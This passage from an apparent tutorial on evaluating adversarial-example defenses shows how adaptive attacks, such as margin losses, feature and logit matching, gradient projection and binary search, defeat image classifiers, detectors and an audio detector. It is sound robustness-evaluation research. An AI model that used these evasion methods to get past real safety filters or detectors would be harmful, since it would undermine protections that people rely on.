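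The attack succeeds when the features are closer to some wrong center $\mu_t$ than to any other center. Tramèr and colleagues therefore minimized the distance to each wrong center in turn:

$$L_t(x') = -\|g(x') - \mu_t\|_2^2$$

Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell below 0.5% at an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.031. This loss isn't perfectly consistent when the features are far from the target center, but once they are within 7.5 units of it, no other center can be closer. The margin loss for this defense is an exact alternative. It is the squared distance to the true center minus the squared distance to the target center, which simplifies to $2\,g(x') \cdot (\mu_t - \mu_y)$ because all the centers are equally far from the origin. Tramèr's group left it as an exercise to test whether PGD with the margin loss would also bring accuracy close to zero.

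Tramèr and colleagues say the original evaluation had no adaptive analysis and used attacks that maximize cross-entropy, but Pang and colleagues describe adaptive versions of PGD that use distances to the centers. The untargeted version moves the features away from the true center, and the targeted version moves them toward a chosen wrong one. With 50 steps at 8/255, these attacks left the model with 24.8% and 26.6% accuracy.

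The untargeted version is inconsistent. Suppose there are two classes, with centers at (10, 0) and (−10, 0), and the first is correct. Moving the features to (25, 0) puts them 15 units from the true center and 35 from the wrong one, so the answer stays the same. Moving them to (−1, 0) puts them 11 units from the true center and 9 from the wrong one, so the answer is wrong. The untargeted loss still favors (25, 0) because it is farther from the true center.

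The original results contain a hint of this problem. At a budget of 16/255, the 50-step targeted attack reduced accuracy to 13.4%, and the untargeted one reduced it to 17.5%. Any image that is classified as the chosen wrong class also counts as an untargeted success, so a good untargeted attack should do at least as well as a targeted one.

The targeted version had essentially the same loss as the later attack, so the loss doesn't explain why one left 26.6% accuracy and the other under 0.5%. Neither paper explains the gap. The most likely reason is that Tramèr's group attacked all nine wrong classes and needed only one success per image. If nine attempts each failed on 26.6% of images independently, all nine would fail on almost no images. Attempts on the same image aren't independent, but trying every class could still explain much of the gap.

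Pang's group also ran PGD for 100 and 200 steps and found that accuracy had settled by step 50. This is a useful check that the attack ran for enough steps, but it can't show that the attack used the right loss or tried enough targets.

### Asymmetrical adversarial training

*Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training* (Yin, Rohde and Kolouri, 2019) trains one detector $h_i$ for each class and uses the detectors in two ways. In the integrated classifier, an ordinary base classifier picks a class, and the defense rejects the input if that class's detector scores it below a threshold $\tau$. The generative classifier, described earlier, uses only the detectors and rejects the input if the highest score is below $\tau$.

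Tramèr and colleagues at first expected this defense to resist their attacks because it is simple and its designers had tested the detectors separately and written an adaptive attack on the whole system.

To fool the integrated classifier, an attacker needs some wrong class $t$ for which two conditions hold:

$$z_t(x') > \max_{i \neq t} z_i(x') \quad \text{and} \quad h_t(x') \ge \tau$$

Yin and colleagues first tried the recipe from the 2017 study of detectors, merging the classifier and the detectors into one function with an extra "adversarial" class. The search stalled. The highest wrong-class logit kept switching between positive and negative while the detector scores stayed far below zero. They then split the attack into two stages:

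$$L(x', y) = \begin{cases} \max_{i \neq y} z_i(x') - z_y(x') & \text{if the base classifier is still right} \\ \max_{i \neq y} h_i(x') & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The first stage is the margin loss and works well. The second raises the highest detector score among the wrong classes, regardless of which class the base classifier predicts. Suppose the true class is "truck", the base classifier now predicts "cat", and the threshold is 0. The cat detector gives −4 and the dog detector −1. If the attack raises the dog detector's score to 2, the loss rises by 3, but the defense still rejects the image because it checks only the cat detector's score. The attack has used part of its perturbation budget to raise a score that doesn't affect the outcome.

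An obvious repair is to raise the detector score of whatever class the base classifier currently predicts. Tramèr and colleagues disliked this option because the prediction may change from one wrong class to another during the run, wasting the work on the first detector. They fixed the target class $t$ at the start instead:

$$L(x', t) = \begin{cases} m_t(x') & \text{if } m_t(x') < \kappa \\ h_t(x') & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad m_t(x') = z_t(x') - \max_{i \neq t} z_i(x')$$

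The attack first makes the base classifier choose $t$ with a small lead of $\kappa$. Any further lead would be wasted, since the defense ignores the base classifier's confidence, so the attack switches to the target's detector. If the lead drops below $\kappa$, the attack goes back to the base classifier. A run with $\kappa = 0.5$ and $\tau = 0$ might go like this:

| Step | Target's lead $m_t$ | Detector score $h_t$ | What the attack raises next |
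| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −3.0 | −5.0 | The lead |
| 20 | 0.6 | −4.2 | The detector score |
| 50 | 0.4 | −1.5 | The lead |
| 52 | 0.6 | −1.6 | The detector score |
| 80 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Nothing, because the attack has succeeded |

The loss falls from −3.0 at the start to −4.2 after 20 steps even though the attack has made progress, so its values are comparable only within a stage. The jump in loss between stages doesn't affect PGD under an $L_\infty$ budget, because PGD uses only the gradient's sign. But an attacker who keeps the image with the highest loss may keep the wrong one, so it is better to run the full defense on each candidate and check its decision.

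Tramèr's group ran 100 PGD steps for each of the nine wrong classes and kept the best result. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the integrated classifier's robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11% at a false-positive rate of 5%. Yin and colleagues use "false positive" in the opposite sense, for an adversarial example that the detector accepts.

For the generative classifier, Yin and colleagues had used $\max_{i \neq y} h_i(x')$ alone. This is the loss from the example with scores of 6 and 2, and it can keep rising without changing the answer even if the perturbation has no limit. The new attack used the same two stages as before but replaced the base classifier's logits with the detector scores:

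$$m_t(x') = h_t(x') - \max_{i \neq t} h_i(x')$$

Once the target's detector leads by $\kappa$, the attack raises that detector's score further so that the defense accepts the image. This attack lowered robust accuracy from 55% to 37%.

Neither version's accuracy fell to 0%, and Tramèr's group thinks a better attack would lower it little further. Nothing in the design suggests gradient masking, and the attack is simple enough that bugs or wasted budget are unlikely. As with other robust models, raising a detector's score with no limit on the perturbation makes the image look like that detector's class. Doubling the PGD steps to 200 and using ten random starts lowered accuracy by only one more point.

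That last check is more convincing here than it was for MMC because the attack now has a suitable loss and tries every wrong class. Yin and colleagues ran a similar check on individual detectors and also found that stronger PGD settings made little difference. Their result was probably right about each detector, but the check could not reveal the fault in the loss for the whole defense. Without a proof of robustness, the 11% and 37% are only upper bounds, and Tramèr's group asks readers to try to lower them, especially the figure for the generative classifier.

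## Matching the internal features of a normal input

A loss built from a defense's decision rule gets complicated when the defense combines many statistics and thresholds. The attacker can instead find a normal input that the defense accepts and assigns to a class that is wrong for the image being attacked, then perturb that image until the network's internal values match those for the normal input.

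Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, introduced such images and called them feature adversaries. The attacker chooses a source image $x$ to perturb, a guide image $x_g$ from another class, and a layer $k$ of the network, then solves

$$\min_{x'} \|\phi_k(x') - \phi_k(x_g)\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

where $\phi_k$ gives the values the network computes at layer $k$. The loss doesn't mention a label, but the label usually changes too. With a budget of 10/255 and the last hidden layer of Caffenet, an early ImageNet classifier, the network gave 95 of 100 images the guide's label and none the source's. The guide was not visible in the perturbed images.

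### Why one loss can defeat two components

Suppose the classifier and the detector both use only the values at layer $k$ or later. If $x'$ matches the guide exactly at layer $k$, all later values match too, so the classifier gives $x'$ the guide's label and the detector gives it the guide's score. The attacker doesn't need to know how the detector calculates that score.

A close match can be enough if the detector accepts any score above a threshold. When the guide's score exceeds that threshold by $m$, and the score changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance between features, the detector accepts any input whose features are within $m/K$ of the guide's. The same argument applies to the classifier's margin.

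Ordinary attacks push an input across a decision boundary, which may give it features unlike those of any normal image. Sabour and colleagues compared ordinary adversarial examples with feature adversaries. For 71% of their feature adversaries on Caffenet, the three nearest neighbors at the last hidden layer were the same as the guide's. A simple statistical model of normal features around the guide also fitted the feature adversaries well, but a similar model fitted ordinary adversarial examples poorly. A detector that looks for unusual features may therefore catch ordinary adversarial examples but miss feature adversaries.

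Feature matching defeated the generative classifier and its detector together in this way. The attack on *The Odds are Odd* is more instructive because the first attempt at matching left out part of what the detector measures.

### The Odds are Odd

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, proposed a detector based on the idea that adversarial examples are less stable under random noise than normal images. Let $y$ be the class the network predicts and $i$ any other class. The detector compares the lead of $y$ over $i$ with and without noise $\eta$. Leaving out a normalization step, the statistic is

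$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\eta\big[z_i(x+\eta) - z_y(x+\eta)\big]}_{s_1} + \underbrace{z_y(x) - z_i(x)}_{s_2}$$

The second term, $s_2$, is the lead without noise, and $s_1$ is the negative of the average lead with noise. Their sum is how far the lead falls on average when the detector adds noise. If this fall exceeds a threshold for any class $i$, the detector rejects the input.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the detector caught 99.1% of ordinary PGD examples at a false-positive rate of 0.2%. Roth and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about the defense and averaged the PGD loss over 100 noisy copies of the image at each step. The detector still caught 71.4% of these examples, at a false-positive rate of 4.5%. They also tried differentiating through the detector's statistic, but the averaging attack was more effective.

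Tramèr and colleagues split the statistic into $s_1$ and $s_2$ to see why these attacks failed. The invented numbers below show the pattern for one wrong prediction, with $i$ as the true class and a threshold of 2. For comparison, the first row shows a normal image that the model classifies correctly.

| Input | Lead without noise ($s_2$) | Average lead with noise ($-s_1$) | Fall in the lead | Detector |
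| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal image | 8 | 7.5 | 0.5 | Accepts |
| PGD | 40 | 10 | 30 | Rejects |
| Smallest successful perturbation | 0.1 | −5 | 5.1 | Rejects |
| PGD with EOT | 40 | 32 | 8 | Rejects |
| Logit matching | 8 | 6.5 | 1.5 | Accepts |
| Logit matching with EOT | 8 | 7.6 | 0.4 | Accepts |

PGD keeps raising the loss after the label has changed, so it produces abnormally confident predictions. Attacks that look for the smallest perturbation, such as C&W, instead stop just past the decision boundary, where the wrong class has only a small lead and noise easily restores the true class.

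Averaging the usual loss over noise makes the prediction more stable but still rewards excess confidence. In the table, PGD with EOT loses only 20% of its lead to noise, but its lead is 40, so it loses 8. At the same rate, a prediction with a normal lead of 8 would lose only 1.6, and the detector would accept it. The attacker therefore needs an image with normal confidence and stability.

Tramèr's group got the ordinary confidence by matching logits. They picked one normal image $x_t$ from each class and used PGD to minimize

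$$\|z(x') - z(x_t)\|_2^2$$

for a wrong class $t$. This attack always fooled the classifier. The detector caught 17% of the examples when it used one source of noise, and 10% when it combined ten sources, a version that has to compute the logits for thousands of noisy copies of each image.

Matching the logits fixes $s_2$ but doesn't guarantee anything about $s_1$, because the logits at $x'$ don't determine the logits at $x' + \eta$. Tramèr's group therefore applied EOT to the matching loss, so that the noisy copies had to match too. The classifier was still wrong every time, and detection fell to 0%, below the detector's false alarm rate on normal images. The failed attack had also used EOT, but to average a different loss.

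### An independent attack and a retrained detector

Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, broke the same defense independently with a very similar method. Instead of copying one image, they calculated two average logit vectors for each class, $h_t$ for clean images and $h'_t$ for noisy ones, and minimized

$$0.25\,\|z(x') - h_t\|_2 + 0.75\,\|z(x'+\eta) - h'_t\|_2$$

Using a separate average for noisy images makes sense because noise shifts the logits of normal images slightly too.

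They also built a stronger detector, a small neural network that takes all the clean and noisy logits as input. The table shows how many adversarial examples each detector caught at a false-positive rate of 5%, for one of the four noise levels they tested.

| Attack | Original test | Neural-network detector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-confidence margin loss | 99.9% | 100% |
| Same loss, averaged over noise | 48.8% | 93.5% |
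| Logit matching | 2.2% | 1.6% |

The averaged attack did fairly well against the original test but failed against the stronger detector, so its logits were still unusual in ways the original test didn't measure. Logit matching worked about equally well against both.

Hosseini and colleagues then trained a new detector on the matched examples, and it caught 62.7% of them, possibly because copying class averages made the logits too typical. Logits from real images vary around the average. When the attacker added the new detector's loss to the matching loss, detection fell to 1.7%. Even after 25 rounds of training against fresh attacks, the detector caught only 2.9%.

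They conclude that logits cannot be used to detect adversarial examples, but their experiments are too narrow to support this. They tested one type of detector on one ordinary CIFAR-10 network, and a different classifier might make logits much harder to match.

### Choosing the layer, target and distance

*Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) describes a ready-made version of feature matching in which the user sets the step size, the number of steps and the layer. The layer matters most, because matching only controls what the network computes after that layer.

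A good layer to match first is the latest one that determines everything the defense uses. If the detector uses only the logits, the attacker can match those, which are just ten numbers on CIFAR-10. If it uses the last hidden layer, the attacker should match that layer, because different features can produce the same logits.

Matching an earlier layer covers more of the defense but is harder. With a budget of 10/255, Sabour's group reduced the distance to the guide to 12% of its original value at Caffenet's last hidden layer, but only to 66% at the second convolutional layer. The difficulty can also depend on how the network was trained. After Caffenet was trained further on a narrower set of photographs, matching its logits still worked well, but matching the last hidden layer often failed.

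The target should be an image that the defense assigns to the wrong class and accepts by a comfortable margin. If the defense is random, both should happen on nearly every random draw. Among such images, the attacker can start with those whose features are closest to the source's. Real images are a safer default than class averages, because there may be no real image with exactly average features. But a single target may be too specific if the attack also has to work on other models. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026), which uses feature matching to make safety filters reject harmless images, warns that perturbations can overfit to details of a single target image.

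One target per source image was enough against The Odds are Odd. If one target fails, the attacker can try an image from each wrong class, as in a multi-targeted attack, and then several images from each. An attack on a detector that scores a whole batch of inputs should use a different target for each input, because a batch of images with nearly identical features would itself be unusual.

Squared Euclidean distance is the usual choice. If the distance is the whole loss, squaring it makes no difference to PGD, because it changes the gradient's length but not its direction. The scale of each feature can matter more. Suppose the match is off by 0.1 in two features whose standard deviations within the class are 0.5 and 0.02. The errors are then 0.2 and 5 standard deviations. Euclidean distance weights them equally, but a detector based on Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for each feature's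 normal variation, would flag the second. Against such a detector, the attacker should use the detector's own distance.

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) matches the features of a whole class. Unusually, the attacker changes each image a great deal, by about 12 in $L_2$ norm, while the classifier keeps the original label. On CIFAR-10, a Mahalanobis detector caught all of these images when the attack ignored it. Adding the Mahalanobis distance to the loss reduced detection to 0%, even for a second detector fitted to separate data, so the attacker didn't need the detector's exact parameters. This may be easier than a normal attack because the features only have to stay close to their original class.

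An attacker can also include the detector's score in the loss instead of matching features. The adaptive test in *USAD* (2026) uses PGD to maximize the cross-entropy loss minus the detection statistic. This loss can rise because the classifier becomes more confidently wrong, even while the input becomes easier to detect. Feature matching avoids this problem because its loss is lowest at the target's features, so moving past them to gain confidence increases the loss. Feature matching would be a useful second test for detectors of this kind.

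### When matching fails

After a failed attack, the attacker should compare the remaining distance to the target with the typical distance between two normal images of the target's class. If the remaining distance is much larger, the attacker needs to change the layer, the target or the search. If it is much smaller and the detector still rejects the input, the detector probably uses information that the attack doesn't match.

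*GraphRectify* (2026) describes detectors that measure the density of hidden features, distances at several layers, attributions (estimates of how much each part of the input contributes to the output), or differences between an input and altered copies of it. Matching a normal input's features at one layer addresses only some of these measurements.

| What the detector reads | Covered by matching one layer? | What the attacker can add |
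| --- | --- | --- |
| Density or distance at that layer or later | Yes, if the match is close | Nothing |
| Earlier layers | Only in part | A match at those layers |
| Responses to noisy or altered copies | Only in part | The same match, averaged over copies |
| Attributions | No | A match between the attributions |
| A second network's features | No | A match in the second network |
| The image itself | No | The detector's own score |

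*FeatureLens* (2025) belongs in the last row. It calculates features directly from the image and passes them to a small separate classifier, so an attacker can match a normal input at every layer of the main network and still be detected. The paper reports high accuracy against four standard sets of adversarial examples, but none of these sets were designed to evade its image features.

An imperfect match can also leave differences that a detector can find. *TRAIT*, the detector in *From Pixels to Trajectory* (2025), tracks how an input's loss changes across versions of the model from different stages of training. In the paper's adaptive attack, the attacker had access to all of these versions and tried to make the perturbed image's losses follow those of the clean original. The remaining difference was small, but TRAIT could still detect it, especially in the early stages of training. A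 feature adversary would instead copy the losses of a normal image from the wrong class, which might be easier to match, so the result doesn't rule out a better attack.

Adversarial training makes a target's internal features harder to match. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) tried to match a target image's features at the last hidden layer of ResNet-50 networks while keeping the perturbed image close to its source. They consistently got close on networks with ordinary training, but adversarially trained networks required perturbations much larger than those used in training. On those networks, an image perturbed without limit came to resemble the target. Sabour's group had found that feature adversaries exist even for networks with random weights and suggested that the network's structure was partly responsible, but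 the later result shows that training can make them much harder to find.

Tramèr's group therefore expects logit matching to work poorly if The Odds are Odd uses an adversarially trained classifier, but they left that combination as an open exercise. A failed match wouldn't show that the combination is robust, because an attacker doesn't need to copy every logit, only to find a wrong prediction whose lead doesn't fall too far when noise is added. Tramèr's group suggests putting the confidence term $s_2$ directly into the loss, which would let the attacker limit the lead without reproducing another image's features.

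## Attacking several parts at once

Feature matching can defeat a classifier and its detector together only if both depend on the layer the attacker matches. Otherwise the attacker has to satisfy a separate condition for each. With one classifier and one detector, the target class's lead $m(x')$ and the detector's clearance $d(x')$ must both be positive. The clearance is how far the detector's score lies on the accepting side of the threshold.

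Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) explain in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* that ordinary PGD isn't designed to fool a classifier and a detector at once. It treats misclassification as the objective and the perturbation budget as the constraint, but the detector adds a second nonlinear condition that fits neither role.

### Weighted sums

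Most attacks on detectors add the two quantities and maximize

$$m(x') + \lambda\, d(x')$$

where the weight $\lambda$ sets how much the detector counts. This loss is inconsistent. With $\lambda = 1$, an image with $m = -0.5$ and $d = 4$ scores 3.5, while one with $m = d = 0.2$ scores only 0.4, although only the second defeats the defense. Bryniarski and colleagues call this perturbation waste: the attack spends its budget on a condition it has already met. Capping each term at a small positive value $\kappa$ removes the reward for waste. The capped sum reaches its maximum, $\kappa(1+\lambda)$, only when both conditions hold.

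Even with capping, the weight has to work at both the start and the end of the attack. If the first term is cross-entropy, its slope with respect to the true class's logit is about 0.01 when that class has a probability of 0.99, and near 1 once the attack has pushed the probability close to zero. A weight that balances the two terms at the end therefore makes the detector's term about 100 times as strong as the first term at the start.

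A 2026 defense shows how much the weight can matter. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor as Probe*, edit one layer of CLIP, a model that matches images to text descriptions, so that adversarial images produce a large response $p(x)$ along a chosen direction. If the response reaches a threshold $\tau$, the defense alters the image before classifying it. The adaptive attack in the paper maximizes

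$$L_{CE}(x', y) - \beta \max\big(p(x') - \tau,\, 0\big)$$

The table gives robust accuracy on ImageNet after ten PGD steps at a budget of 1/255.

| Weight $\beta$ | CLIP without the defense | CLIP with the defense |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.0% | 39.6% |
| 0.01 | 0.1% | 34.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.3% | 27.2% |
| 1 | 2.6% | 34.7% |

An evaluator who had tried only the weights 0 and 1 would have overestimated the defense by 7.5 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that a large weight weakens the attack. The middle column supports this, since even undefended CLIP classifies more images correctly at $\beta = 1$.

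The 27.2% is still only an upper bound, and it comes from the defense's own designers. They tried four widely spaced weights and reported the result for each separately. Counting an image as robust only if all four attacks fail on it could lower the figure without running any new attacks. The detector's term stops rewarding further evasion at the threshold, but the cross-entropy term keeps rewarding confidence the attack doesn't need after the label has changed. The loss also leaves out the step that alters flagged images, so the attack can only try to escape detection and can't look for an image that stays adversarial after the alteration.

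That second route can be better, for example against *ATAC* (Su and Balogh, 2025), another defense for CLIP. *ATAC* compares an image's internal representation with those of five flipped or rotated copies. If the differences point in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity $c$ above 0.85, the defense treats the image as adversarial and moves its representation along the average difference.

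Plain PGD was clearly the wrong attack here, because across 13 datasets the defended model was right on 80.9% of attacked images but only 60.2% of clean ones. On six of those datasets, raising the perturbation budget from 4/255 to 127.5/255 increased accuracy from 81.4% to 88.7%. Su and Balogh explain that untargeted PGD pushes the image straight away from its true class, and the defense can estimate that direction and reverse it.

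They wrote two adaptive attacks, both with a weight of 1. "Avoid" maximizes the loss of the uncorrected model minus $c$, so that the correction never starts. "Lure" maximizes the loss of the corrected model plus $c$, so that the correction starts and produces a wrong answer. On six datasets at 4/255, accuracy averaged about 80% under PGD, 25% under Avoid and 8% under Lure. (These averages come from the individual results and are slightly higher than those printed in the paper.)

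The two terms in Avoid conflict, because raising the untargeted loss makes the differences more alike, which the second term penalizes. In Lure, the two terms reinforce each other. Su and Balogh describe the remaining accuracy as nontrivial robustness, but this result also comes from the designers' own test, which used ten steps and a single weight. A longer Lure attack, or one that stopped rewarding $c$ above 0.85, might leave very little accuracy.

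### One classifier with a "rejected" class

Carlini and Wagner avoided a separate weight for the detector in 2017 by merging it with the classifier. Suppose the classifier has logits $z_1, \dots, z_N$ and the detector outputs $D(x)$, which is positive when it rejects. The merged function keeps the $N$ logits and adds one for rejection:

$$G_{N+1}(x) = \big(D(x) + 1\big)\cdot \max_j z_j(x)$$

If the logits are 5, 2 and 1 and $D = -0.4$, the new logit is 3, and the first class still wins. If $D = 0.2$, the new logit is 6, and the merged classifier outputs "rejected". An ordinary targeted attack on $G$ therefore has to evade the detector as well as raise the target class's logit above those of the other classes. Carlini and Wagner chose this form because it is mostly linear, so its size doesn't vary by orders of magnitude during the attack.

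They used it against a detector that Gong and colleagues had trained to separate normal from adversarial images. On MNIST, the C&W attack succeeded every time, with a mean $L_2$ distortion of 2.31, compared with 2.05 for the undefended network. On CIFAR-10, the detector raised the distortion by less than 5%.

The formula has two weaknesses. First, it works only if the largest logit is positive. If the largest logit is −2 and $D = 0.2$, the new logit is −2.4, so the merged classifier accepts an image that the detector rejects. This may be why the merged attack stalled for Yin and colleagues, whose highest wrong-class logit kept changing sign. Second, when an image already has the target label but the detector still rejects it, the attack can shrink the remaining gap, $D \cdot z_t$, by lowering $z_t$ without changing the detector's output. With $D = 0.5$, reducing $z_t$ from 6 to 2 cuts the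 gap from 3 to 1.

Setting $G_{N+1} = \max_j z_j + D$ fixes both problems, because the difference between $G_{N+1}$ and the largest logit is then exactly $D$. But the detector's output and the logits may have very different scales, and rescaling one of them reintroduces a weight.

### Alternating and projecting gradients

The attacker can also work on whichever condition currently fails, instead of combining the two quantities. Bryniarski and colleagues call this selective gradient descent. It follows $\nabla m$ while the target class isn't the top prediction and $\nabla d$ otherwise, similar to the staged loss against asymmetrical adversarial training. It needs no weight to balance the two quantities, but if their gradients point in nearly opposite directions, each step undoes part of the last one.

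Their second method removes the part of each step that would affect the other condition:

$$g = \begin{cases} \nabla m - \dfrac{\nabla m \cdot \nabla d}{\|\nabla d\|^2}\,\nabla d & \text{if } m \le 0 \\[2ex] \nabla d - \dfrac{\nabla d \cdot \nabla m}{\|\nabla m\|^2}\,\nabla m & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The upper direction is perpendicular to $\nabla d$, so a small step along it leaves the detector's score nearly unchanged. The lower direction does the same for the classifier.

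In this example, an image has only two pixels and the gradients are constant, with $\nabla m = (3, 1)$ and $\nabla d = (-1, 1)$. The plain sum is $(2, 2)$, which raises $m$ but leaves $d$ unchanged because $(-1)\cdot 2 + 1 \cdot 2 = 0$. Projection gives the same direction as long as the target class isn't leading. Once it leads, projection switches to $(-0.4, 1.2)$, which raises $d$ and leaves $m$ unchanged. The table shows three attacks that start at $m = -1.0$ and $d = -0.4$ and move by 0.05 times their chosen direction at each step.

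| Step | Plain sum: $m$, $d$ | Alternating: $m$, $d$ | Projected: $m$, $d$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −1.0, −0.4 | −1.0, −0.4 | −1.0, −0.4 |
| 3 | 0.2, −0.4 | 0.5, −0.7 | 0.2, −0.4 |
| 9 | 2.6, −0.4 | 0.5, −0.3 | 0.2, 0.08 |
| 13 | 4.2, −0.4 | 0.1, 0.1 | Already succeeded |

Optimizing the plain sum never changes the detector's score, however long the attack runs. Alternating eventually satisfies every condition, though it temporarily worsens each one in turn. A weighted sum would also have worked for any $\lambda$ between 1 and 5, but on a real network the gradients change at every step, and so does the range of useful weights.

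Bryniarski and colleagues tried their methods on four detectors that nobody had yet broken. They picked a wrong target class at random for each image and fixed the false-positive rate at 5%. These are the success rates at an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.01.

| Detector | What it checks | Original evaluation | Alternating | Projected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honeypot | Internal values typical of patterns planted during training | 2% | 99.8% | 100% |
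| Dense Layer Analysis | Internal values, judged by a second network | At most 13% | 83% | 37.4% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency | Disagreement with a second classifier that sees a transformed image | At most 9% | 91.1% | 93.1% |
| Steganalysis | Statistics of differences between neighboring pixels | 3% | Not run | 98.8% |

At a budget of 0.031, every attack succeeded at least 99.6% of the time. For steganalysis, they replaced the published ensemble with their own network trained on the pixel statistics, so that result is more about the statistics than the exact detector. The detectors are clearly broken, but they compared their attacks with the original evaluations rather than with a well-tuned weighted sum, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from alternating or projecting.

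Projection did much worse than alternating on Dense Layer Analysis, and the paper doesn't explain why. One possible reason is that the two gradients sometimes agreed. A step along $\nabla m$ would then have helped against the detector too, but projection removed the part of the step that did so. Projection also removes most of the gradient when the two are almost exactly opposed. At a cosine similarity of −0.99, it keeps only 14% of the gradient's length, and at −1 it keeps nothing.

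The printed update subtracts the wrong projection, which can spoil an implementation. Read in the usual notation, it gives $\nabla m$ minus the projection of $\nabla d$ onto $\nabla m$, which is only a rescaled $\nabla m$. In the two-pixel example, this is $(3.6, 1.2)$, which has the same direction as $(3, 1)$, so the attack would be the alternating one with a different step length. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024), which proposes training detectors on adversarial examples, prints the update in the same form. An attacker can check the code by confirming that the dot product of each step with the other gradient is zero.

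PGD's sign operator can also undo the projection. It turns the projected direction $(-0.4, 1.2)$ into $(-1, 1)$, which is just $\nabla d$ again, so $m$ falls with each step. Under an $L_\infty$ budget, the attacker should therefore normalize the projected gradient by its length, which preserves its direction, instead of taking signs. Clipping pixels at the edge of the budget still changes the direction a little.

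### Searching between two points

Some detectors have tests that no convenient loss describes. One example is the detector that Hu and colleagues proposed in *Turning a Weakness into a Strength*, which rejects an input $x$ if either of the following holds:

$$\sum_i \big|f(x+\eta)_i - f(x)_i\big| > \tau_1 \qquad \text{or} \qquad \text{steps}(x) > \tau_2$$

where $f(x)_i$ is the probability of class $i$, $\eta$ is random Gaussian noise, and $\text{steps}(x)$ is the number of gradient steps an attack needs to change the label. The noise test favors confident predictions far from a decision boundary, and the step test favors images close to one.

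Their adaptive attack added up four losses. One was meant to make the classifier wrong, one to keep the prediction stable under noise, and two to put the image within a single gradient step of another label. The last two were not differentiable, so the attack used BPDA. Only the first loss had an adjustable weight. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that it dominated and that the others hardly changed the result.

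They found the missing sign operator because PGD's success rate differed so much between two losses. At a budget of 0.1, it was 8.5% with cross-entropy and over 32% with the margin loss, while the two usually differ by a few points at most. Without the sign operator, the length of each step depends on the length of the gradient. For cross-entropy, the gradient's length can range from 1 for an uncertain prediction to $10^{-5}$ or less for a confident one. It varies far less for the margin loss.

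In the detector, the same omission inflates the step count for images the model classifies confidently, because their gradient steps are tiny no matter where the boundary is. Hu and colleagues told Tramèr's group that they had left the operator out on purpose.

The two tests conflict less than they appear to. Suppose the boundary near a CIFAR-10 image is flat, and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of the 3,072 values. The noise vector is about $55\sigma$ long, but it moves the image toward the boundary by only about $\sigma$, because most of it runs parallel to the boundary. Noise therefore almost never pushes an image across a boundary $5\sigma$ away, but an attack that moves the image straight toward the boundary needs a perturbation only about $5\sigma$ long.

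Tramèr and colleagues therefore looked for such a point directly. They ran 100 steps of PGD, with the sign operator, to get a confident adversarial example $x'$, then considered the line between it and the original image $x$:

$$x_\alpha = \alpha x' + (1-\alpha)x$$

The first version of the attack tried 1,000 values of $\alpha$. This took several minutes per image, because the detector runs PGD for every value, and the search sometimes failed because the value that worked was below $10^{-4}$. The next version used binary search, which narrows the range to about 0.00006 in 14 evaluations, while an evenly spaced grid would need more than 16,000.

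Suppose the noise test passes for $\alpha$ above 0.30 and the step test for $\alpha$ below 0.36. The search tries the middle of the range each time:

| $\alpha$ | Noise test | Step test | Next move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | Passes | Fails | Lower $\alpha$, toward the original |
| 0.25 | Fails | Passes | Raise $\alpha$, toward $x'$ |
| 0.375 | Passes | Fails | Lower $\alpha$ |
| 0.3125 | Passes | Passes | Stop |

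If both tests fail at some point, the search restarts with a new $x'$. The attack should also confirm that the label is wrong, because the unmodified image usually passes both tests and a search without this check could return it.

The paper gives these moves in reverse. When the prediction on the image is too confident, the paper raises the lower limit of $\alpha$, which by the definition of $x_\alpha$ moves the search back toward the confident example. In the table's example, $\alpha$ would go from 0.5 to 0.75 and on toward 1. The error might instead be in the definition, since swapping $x$ and $x'$ would make the printed moves correct. The remark about values below $10^{-4}$ gives this some support. Under the printed definition, such a value would change every pixel by far less than one brightness level, which is hard to reconcile with a confident wrong prediction. Anyone who reuses the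 attack should check the direction against the released code or a few test images.

The attack reduced accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector caught none of the adversarial images on either dataset. Tramèr and colleagues left open whether feature matching would also have worked.

### Terms that agree

A plain sum of the terms can be enough when one input can satisfy them all. Temporal Dependency, an audio detector, is an example. It compares a transcript of the first part of a recording with the start of the full transcript, ignoring spaces and counting the letters that differ. In the version that Tramèr and colleagues attacked, the length of the first part is chosen at random between 20% and 80% of the recording.

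They wanted the system to transcribe a chosen phrase $t$, and minimized

$$L\big(f(x'), t\big) + L\big(f(x'_{\text{pre}}), t_{\text{pre}}\big)$$

where $x'_{\text{pre}}$ is the first part of the recording, and $t_{\text{pre}}$ is the start of $t$, cut to the length of that part's current transcript. They had expected to need a separate weight for each term, but decided to add one only if the simple version failed, and it didn't.

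Choosing $t_{\text{pre}}$ to match the final target phrase, rather than the current transcript, keeps the two terms from conflicting. Suppose the target is "open the door" and the full recording is currently transcribed as "often a floor". The detector compares the first part with the current transcript, so one option is to push the first part toward "often". But the first term is already pushing the whole recording, including its beginning, toward "open the door", so the two terms would push the same stretch of sound in different directions. If both aim at the final phrase, a recording transcribed as "open the door" throughout satisfies both.

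To handle the random length, they required the attack to work at 25%, 50% and 75% of the recording at once, and found that it also worked for lengths in between. Whenever the attack succeeded, they tightened the distortion limit and continued. The median $L_\infty$ distortion was 46 on a scale of 65,536, compared with 41 without the detector.

### Votes and combined detectors

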